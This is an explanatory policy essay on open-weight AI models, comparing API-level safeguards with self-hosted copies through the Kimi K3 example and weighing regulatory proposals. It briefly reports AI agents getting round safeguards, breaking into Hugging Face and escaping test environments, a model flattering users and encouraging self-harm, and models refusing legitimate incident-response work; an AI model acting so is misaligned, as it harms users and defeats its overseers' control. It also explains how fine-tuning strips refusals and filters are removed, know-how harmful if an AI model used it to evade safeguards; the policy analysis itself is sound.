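# Open-weight AI models and the limits of regulating commercial API providers

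## Which safety controls depend on an API and which travel with the weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service. Customers' software sends requests to the model, which runs on someone else's computers, through an application programming interface (API). Many of the precautions that AI companies take against misuse depend on the API, where the company can check who is asking, read the request, refuse it and cut the customer off. People who have a copy of the weights can run the model without going through the company's API, so they can avoid these controls.

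Kimi K3, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows why it matters whether a safety control depends on an API or travels with the weights, because people can reach the same model in three ways. A security tester hired by an office might ask it for a program that breaks into a particular make of office router, and a thief might ask for the same program in the same words.

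### One request by three routes

A request to Kimi K3 for a router exploit can go through Moonshot AI's own API, where the model was available before its weights were released, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The request then reaches Moonshot's computers from an account registered with Moonshot. The company can screen the request before the model processes it, check the answer before sending it, and keep a record. It can also notice if the same account asked about four other routers the week before, and close the account. If K3 provides router exploits too readily, Moonshot can change the model or its filters, and every customer gets the change at once. Moonshot may use many of these controls or few.

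The same request can also go to a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models made by others and sells access to them. Databricks, a US data-software company, hosts Kimi models. NVIDIA also serves K3, as a trial under its own terms, with a notice that it neither developed nor owns the model. The host can see, filter, log or refuse the request, while Moonshot need not see it. Databricks' terms allow it to suspend or end a customer's access immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Those terms add two prohibitions for Kimi models, against using the model to build a competitor and against removing its notices. Both protect Moonshot's business, so a ban for attempted burglary would have to rest on Databricks' general agreement. Patching is harder for hosted open-weight models. Moonshot can publish a corrected model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier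 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a correction to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

The user can also self-host, which means running downloaded weights on computers they own or rent, with no model provider in between. K3's weights are on Hugging Face, a model hub (a site for downloading weights). Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp can run such files, and OpenAI recommends both for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. The router request now goes to a machine the user controls. If the machine is rented, the rental company knows who pays for it but does not handle the requests. No model provider can log the request or ban the user. K3 may still refuse, because its refusal training is part of the weights, but the user can train that away and ignore any corrected version Moonshot publishes later.

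Self-hosting a model of this size is expensive. In early 2025, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running DeepSeek v3, then a leading open-weight model, required eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which cost $256,000 before servers. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1.56 terabytes would require twelve, at about $384,000 at the same prices. Small models need much less hardware. The paper notes that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

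Open-weight models can still be governed when people use them through a hosting company. A request to a Kimi model on Databricks passes through a company with a legal department and a customer list, and a legislature can put duties on that company much as it can on the developer of a closed model. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, also has some control over hosts through its licences. The K3 licence, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to any company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. It requires the company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* says that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds that threshold.

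Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter as soon as the weights were out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is roughly a word fragment). Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing cost. If they are right, most use of K3 will pass through some company's API, even though anyone may download the model.

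### What a developer publishes, and what it usually keeps

Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials until the model can predict text and eventually produce it. The weights are the final settings of those dials. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its code and with permission to use, change and redistribute it. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. Most developers who publish weights keep those back, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary*. Moonshot also uses that term for K3. This is a problem for safety because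 the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, for good or ill, but an auditor would want the parts that stay private.

A licence can forbid particular uses, but it does little to stop a user nobody can monitor. For example, Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited (Özcan et al.).

Releasing large language models with open weights became more common in 2023, when Meta released Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, drew wide attention to the practice in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, under a far looser licence than K3's, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss models that August. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Google both had open-weight model families but kept their strongest systems closed, and the US start-up Thinking Machines had released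 an open-weight model called Inkling. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026, and within days demand exceeded its computing capacity so far that it stopped taking new subscribers. It published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

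### The controls that need an API

API-level controls are measures that work only while somebody controls access to the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) catalogued twenty ways to govern a model in use, checked them against the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. For example, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic limits customers on its first usage tier to 50 requests a minute and those on the fourth to 4,000, and it can slow, suspend or close an account when it finds misuse. The table shows the main controls and what happens to each in a self-hosted copy.

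| Control | On an API | In a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider opens the account and can ask for documents | There is no account |
| Logging and monitoring | The provider stores requests and can look for patterns of abuse | Any record is in the user's hands |
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program blocks prohibited material | The user can leave the program out |
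| Rate limits | The provider caps requests per minute | The hardware sets the only cap |
| Limits by country | The provider chooses where to offer the model | The file crosses borders like any other |
| Suspension and bans | The provider closes the account | There is nothing to close |
| Labels on AI-made content | The provider can add a watermark to each output | The user can run the model without it |
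| Updates and withdrawal | The provider changes or retires the model for everyone | The old copy keeps working |

The controls in the middle column can be defeated. Ansari also rated each control against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles (the developer, the company deploying the model, the end user, and the person who retrains it). Ansari rated output filtering adequate against two of them, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. Users do get closed models to answer requests that should be refused, and customers have used some providers' paid retraining services to strip safeguards from closed models. The provider's advantage is that it can detect these attacks and respond.

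Once a model's weights are published, filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, because they are separate programs that run alongside the model. A developer can publish them together with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, but describes such safeguards as trivial to disable.

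Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used when others host it themselves. A provider that logs API requests can discover an unanticipated kind of misuse and write a rule against it. The developer of a self-hosted model has to infer misuse from indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at abuse of comparable closed models and at the altered versions that people upload to public hubs.

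The third loss is the ability to withdraw a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that if attackers retrain the released model to cause harm, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

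A developer or hub can still stop offering the download, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that to slow the spread, but existing copies remain. These copies also spread beyond the country that allowed the release, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer's strongest control over an open-weight model comes before publication. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the model was available only through Z.AI's own service, the company could still have changed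 its mind about releasing the weights.

### What stays in the file

Two kinds of safeguard are part of the weights, so they do reach the self-hosted copy. One is refusal training: before release, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, until it declines most requests like the one about the router. This works against users who run the model unmodified, but poorly against those who fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of compliance with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo even methods designed to resist it. Once one skilled person has altered a model and uploaded the result, others can download it without doing any training themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

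The other safeguard is to remove dangerous material, such as information on making pathogens, from the training data so that the model never learns it. The resulting gap in knowledge resists fine-tuning far better than refusals do, because there is no suppressed ability for a user to restore. But a user who has the missing information from elsewhere can include it in the request, and the model may then be able to use it.

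### What open weights are good for

Open weights are useful largely because of the same features that defeat API-level controls. No provider can read the requests, which is dangerous when the user is a thief but useful to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or to a firm with trade secrets. Nor can a provider withdraw or alter a copy that someone has downloaded. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model behind an API may change without notice, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as its owner wants. That stability matters to anyone who has tested a product against one version or needs to repeat an experiment.

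The equipment to run a large model is expensive, but self-hosting can be cheaper in the long run than paying by the token, and a small model built for one task can perform well at little cost. Owners of a copy can also retrain it freely, for example for a language with few speakers or for a specialised trade that a commercial developer has no reason to serve.

Some research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often needs direct access to its parameters, which an API does not give. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Security teams also benefit, since they can run and adapt a model on their own machines while they look for flaws or respond to an attack. So not everything that escapes API-level control is a loss to safety.

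A law requiring commercial providers to check identities and filter requests would apply to Moonshot's API and Databricks, but not to a model running on the user's own machine. The thief targeting the router would then have a reason to run the model locally, but might lack the money or skill to do so. It is an open question whether rules that cover only some ways of accessing a model reduce the total risk, and by how much.

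## The view that governing commercial providers still lowers risk

Supporters of rules for commercial providers argue that the rules lower total risk even if part of AI use escapes them. Few think the rules would be enough on their own. Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies where somebody can intervene, and that models like Kimi K3 "completely change this" if anyone can download them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to a statement the company published in July 2026.

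Some critics suspect Anthropic of protecting its business because it sells closed models, but the legislators behind AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have made similar arguments. The four main arguments are that controls on closed models give defenders time, small obstacles deter casual misusers, providers can report what they see, and some dangers arise inside the leading companies regardless of what anyone else publishes.

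### Time for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company decided not to offer it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it instead gave about fifty organisations early access so that they could repair important software. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

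Proponents argue that dangerous abilities appear in closed models before open ones. Until an open model catches up, the closed model's developer can decide who gets to use those abilities, and defenders with early access can fix weaknesses that attackers would later exploit. Proponents conclude that rules that make developers careful about releasing such models reduce harm, even though the same abilities will eventually be available to download.

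The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag between closed and open models an "adaptation buffer". The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore thinks it is futile to try to permanently block access to abilities such as helping a novice attack a power grid. But she considers the existing lag valuable, and would use it to train infrastructure operators, build the newest AI into defensive software and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics.

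Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a developer that gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights after a fixed time, τ. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the weights come out, and also before sophisticated attackers get a comparable model some other way, such as theft or a foreign release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that the defenders are in time is then

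$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of these events happens before publication. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, so attackers take slightly over a year on average to find a substitute. With a six-month head start, defenders who take three months on average to deploy would have about a 74% chance of finishing in time, while those who take a year on average would have about a 32% chance.

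This argument fails if fixing software flaws takes longer than open-weight developers need to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, which Clark cites. Anthropic says the slowest steps are now verifying flaws, disclosing them and getting patches out, rather than finding them.

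It also matters who gets early access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that Mythos went first to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already afford good security. By then Anthropic had announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, but it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools.

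Controls can also slow defenders down. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need 1.43 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while sophisticated attackers need 1.05, so withholding the model leaves the attackers ahead. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access, with fewer blocks for qualifying security professionals. That should help, but the case for delay is still much stronger for organisations on the list than for everyone else.

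### Obstacles to casual misuse

Many people who might misuse AI have little skill and little commitment to a plan. If they try the most convenient service first and it refuses, some will give up even though another model would have helped. On these assumptions, rules for commercial services prevent some harm even if they don't stop determined people. The thief in the router example could look for an altered model and a machine to run it on, but some thieves would not make that effort.

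Commey gives a reason to think that restrictions affect opportunistic misusers most. At Commey's illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute for a restricted model within a year. Publishing the weights would therefore add, on average, only 39% of the model's usefulness to what that attacker would have had by then. An opportunistic misuser would gain nearly all of the model's usefulness, because they have almost no other way to get the capability.

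Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line for chemical and biological weapons. The lower of its two thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. At this level, the company recommends that developers make their safeguards hard to bypass and guard against opportunistic theft of the weights. It recommends protection against well-resourced teams only at the higher threshold.

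Some evidence suggests that would-be attackers are often inept. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) points out that the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. An obstacle would stop inept attackers more easily than it would stop a state laboratory. They would also benefit most from an AI model that didn't refuse to help.

The argument fails if unrestricted models become as easy to use as restricted ones. If a website offered an altered open-weight model in a browser, at the usual price and with no filters, a user refused elsewhere could find it with a few minutes of searching. The argument is also much weaker if a few determined people cause most of the serious harm, because the obstacles would then mainly stop people who cause little of it.

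### What providers can report

A provider can see how customers use its models and what goes wrong in its own tests, which outsiders mostly can't. If the law makes the provider share what it learns, governments and other companies can prepare for dangers they would otherwise discover later, perhaps from an attack. The information is also useful beyond the provider's own customers, because a trick that appears on a closed model this year may work on an open one next year.

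California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on this argument. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, explained it in an interview, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if they skipped safety testing and something bad happened. SB 53 requires disclosure instead. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their full safety policies, smaller ones can publish summaries, and developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who warn of a danger even when their employer has broken no law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the result as "a continuous feedback loop".

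Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), says Anthropic supported such laws because the evidence they produced would help legislators write more precise ones later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His proposal would require outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Companies would also have to promptly report safety incidents in those areas.

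Reports from commercial providers are much less valuable if the worst misuse happens on self-hosted models. The reports would then cover an increasingly harmless part of AI use, and a government might wrongly conclude from a year with few reported incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI that AI misuse had caused little harm overall.

Companies may also report badly. Wiener expects disputes over how much they can black out as trade secrets, and SB 53 allows a developer to admit that it has no safety policy, on the theory that embarrassment will keep developers from going without one. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. Illinois has since passed a law that requires outside auditors.

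### Dangers inside the leading companies

Some risks arise before any customer uses a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* considers AI systems that staff at Anthropic and its competitors use heavily in their own work. A system with bad goals could interfere with how the company trains later models, or with the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees, including the chief executive, could misuse internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product.

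The companies broadly accept that some of these risks are real. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies address AI that improves AI on its own.

The argument here is that the companies building the strongest models create these dangers, and that those companies are few, well known and within reach of the law, so rules for them can reduce the dangers regardless of what anyone else publishes. Toner's case for adapting to the spread of AI explicitly leaves out loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She thinks rules aimed at the frontier are more realistic than rules aimed at a fixed level of capability, since training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are harder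 to hide than a computer in a basement.

In September 2026 Senator Scott Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois AI safety laws, in asking the leading AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent checks, until safety research catches up. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had got round safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In their letter, quoted in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from Wiener's office, they wrote, "These behaviors are alarming and should serve as a warning shot to us all."

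Filtering customers' requests would do nothing about most of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses, much as American law already does in finance and insurance. That approach would suit internal risks, which call for storing weights securely, monitoring the company's own AI agents and limiting what any one employee can do. Even strict rules for APIs could omit all of these measures.

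This argument could fail if a developer the law doesn't cover took the lead. The most dangerous internal work would then happen where the rules didn't apply, and the rules might have contributed to this by slowing the developers they did cover. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet. Of the four arguments, this one depends least on what open-weight developers do, as long as they stay behind the frontier.

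### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the decisions they control. This principle answers the possible objection that it is unfair to put duties on Anthropic or Databricks when someone running the same kind of model at home has none. A model's developer controls its training, testing and release. A model hub controls what it checks before distributing a file. The company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can use, which actions need a person's approval and what to log. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

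A model may write a command that would delete a company's database. The command can do damage only if somebody has given the software permission to run it, so that person should answer for the permission. By the same reasoning, a provider that can close a burglar's account should have to answer for leaving it open, though the developer of a downloaded model has no such account to close.

Wiener applied the principle to SB 1047 in 2024. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he gave assurances that the requirement to be able to shut a model down would apply only to models in the developer's possession, and that developers wouldn't be liable for a model someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The AI Alliance used the same principle to oppose New York's RAISE Act, which it said would make developers liable for uses "they cannot control".

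Buytaert acknowledges that developers of open-weight models lose control because they choose to publish, and that for a dangerous enough model that choice "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". If responsibility follows control, developers should answer for the decision to publish. Buytaert strongly supports open weights and would let a government block publication only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

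### Is a leaky rule useless?

CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* argues that restrictions are unlikely to keep determined hackers from getting comparable AI. At best they delay the hackers, and at worst they put defenders at a disadvantage. Many people go further and conclude that a rule with such a large gap is pointless.

But most regulation has gaps. Buytaert notes that American states set alcohol limits for drivers and license bars, which can lose their licences and in many states are liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. People can still get drunk at home and drive, but nobody concludes that bars should be free to serve anyone, because the rules are worth having even if they prevent only some crashes.

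AI laws also leave gaps on purpose. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its supporters raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), Bores said the RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025, covered only "the absolute largest builders".

The comparison with bars is weak because models can be copied for free. Someone who drinks at home avoids the rules on bars for one evening, but once a model without refusals is uploaded, everyone who downloads it can avoid the rules on commercial providers. The number of people avoiding those rules can therefore grow even if no more people have the skill to make such a model.

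It can also grow as the technology gets cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have been able to limit at great cost because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI requires no equivalent material that governments could guard. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about traces in ordinary soil.

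For a common crime such as fraud, a rule that stops some attempts still prevents some of the harm. An engineered pandemic would take only one successful attempt, so a rule that stops only some attempts can lower the odds but is much less reassuring.

Amodei prefers to compare AI models to aircraft. He wants the government to be able to have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", much as a regulator can ground an unsafe plane. Both are possible with a closed model, but the comparison fails for open weights because their release can't be reversed, so the government would have to act before the developer published them.

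## The view that the release of weights must itself be governed

Others think rules for API providers accomplish little as long as developers are free to publish equally capable weights, so they want policy to cover the release itself. They disagree about whether that means testing models, withholding some of them, limiting who can download them or paying for safer ones.

### The weakest-link argument

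A person set on causing serious harm can choose whichever model helps most. If every closed model refuses and an open-weight model of similar ability complies, stricter rules for the closed models won't affect that person. This is a weakest-link argument, in which the risk depends on the most capable model outside the rules.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model available in mid-2026, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both medical and weapons uses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable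 American models refused nearly all of them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can also make it better at a particular task. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, gives the example of training a model further on virology protocols. An open-weight model that is less capable overall than the best closed models might therefore still be more useful for one kind of attack.

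Publishing weights is also permanent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in July, no government order to the company could have shut that model off worldwide.

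### When the weakest link sets the risk

The argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. If closed models refuse to write scam messages and half the offenders give up instead of looking for an open-weight model, roughly half of the AI-assisted losses disappear, assuming those who give up would have stolen about as much as the rest. The quality of the best open-weight model matters only for the offenders who look for one.

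The number of attempts to engineer a pandemic affects the risk, even though the weakest-link view seems to fit a case where one success is enough. Suppose ten people try to start a pandemic with a model's help, and rules for providers stop nine of them. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If each had a 90% chance, it falls only from near certainty to 90%. So the weakest link sets the risk only if the people stopped by one provider will switch models, or if those who do switch are very likely to succeed or so numerous that at least one will succeed.

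It therefore matters who the attackers are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing them by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A funded group with a trained biologist is strong in most of these areas and would probably find the least guarded model, while a lone amateur might not. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. However, a third-party host with no filters would remove much of that obstacle.

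*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The baseline is a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards, so the estimate roughly measures the deaths added by open release alone. Most of them come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest must come from the excess over 0.1% and from the possibility of much worse pandemics. The post calls its figure very uncertain. A commenter calculated that the estimate would raise expected deaths from epidemics by about 4% over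 their average since 1900.

Even so, the post advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. It argues that open weights help outside researchers study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. By reducing the chance of a takeover, which the post puts at roughly 30%, this probably prevents more deaths than the releases cause. Readers who think that chance is much lower, or who expect companies to give researchers better access to closed models, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same death toll. According to the post, release would probably do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research by perhaps half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

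The risk of losing control of AI depends more on the strongest model than on the least guarded one. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger comes from the leading companies' internal systems, because current open-weight models are not capable enough to start improving themselves and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for this. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence.

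### The same tests for open and closed models

The least restrictive proposal is to test capable open-weight models before release, as governments have begun to do with closed ones. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary testing framework that excluded open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, for The Wall Street Journal, that only American makers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would have to submit their models for testing.

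*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues against this exemption on the grounds that ordinary use of open-weight models is risky too, and doesn't rely on the weakest-link argument. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no reason to exempt that version from tests its predecessor needed, since a model can misbehave in the same way whether or not its weights are public. According to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

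Many people object that such tests are pointless because a misuser can remove the safeguards and then run a different model from the one the government tested. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. The reply works for accidents, which mostly happen to people who use a model without modifying it, but it is weaker for deliberate misuse. A useful test for misuse would have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, because an attacker would run that version.

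Amodei also wants open and closed models to face the same tests. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei says the company has never advocated banning open weights, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The tests would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The results would show whether open-weight models are more dangerous. Amodei suspects they may be in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

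Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this kind of scrutiny could protect the biggest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The exemption for weaker models would cover most small developers, but not one like Moonshot that competes directly with Anthropic.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limit is more serious for open weights, because nobody can reverse their release. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

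### Thresholds and tiers

Some proposals would respond to this uncertainty by requiring more evidence of safety before developers release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues argue that warning signs should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, since a closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. Above a high enough threshold, the developer would keep the weights private. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

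The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has the most developed plan for levels of access between fully open and fully closed. In its report, Özcan and colleagues propose that the safer a model is shown to be, the more openly it can be released. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as dbGaP and UK Biobank restrict access to biomedical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not fit any safe tier, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

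Restricted downloads are the weak part of this plan because a single leaked copy of a model would turn a restricted release into a public one. Leaked patient data are also harmful, but they don't become a tool for thousands of strangers. The sandbox prevents such leaks by keeping the weights with the developer, but this makes the model effectively closed.

Thresholds face a different difficulty, because a threshold that only one company observes has little effect once another company has crossed it. This follows from the weakest-link argument. If the risk depends on the best model already available, a second model of the same ability adds little to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the amount by which a release increases danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in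 August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to Zhang. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K2 performed comparably, and anyone could already download them. OpenAI concluded that its release could add to biological risk, and went ahead.

Özcan and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025. Anthropic had warned that Opus 4 might be able to help with weapons of mass destruction, while an updated R1, open to everyone, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. Özcan and colleagues concluded that developers need common standards, because one company's precautions can't make up for a hasty release by another.

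### Duties for hosts and limits on Chinese models

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail its tests, and would enforce the ban by making it illegal for companies to distribute or run them. Most people get weights from a hub like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy compares the ban with gun control, which doesn't disarm every criminal but still makes guns harder to get. The comparison is fair for attackers who need a host, but it hardly applies to those who already have the weights and a machine to run them on.

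In August, the national security journal Just Security published a proposal aimed specifically at Chinese models. CAISI would first test the models quickly and publish the results, at a cost of about $60 million a year. It would then write standards for American cloud hosts and coding platforms, and finally restrict models that fall short. Hosts currently promise very little. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, and it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly.

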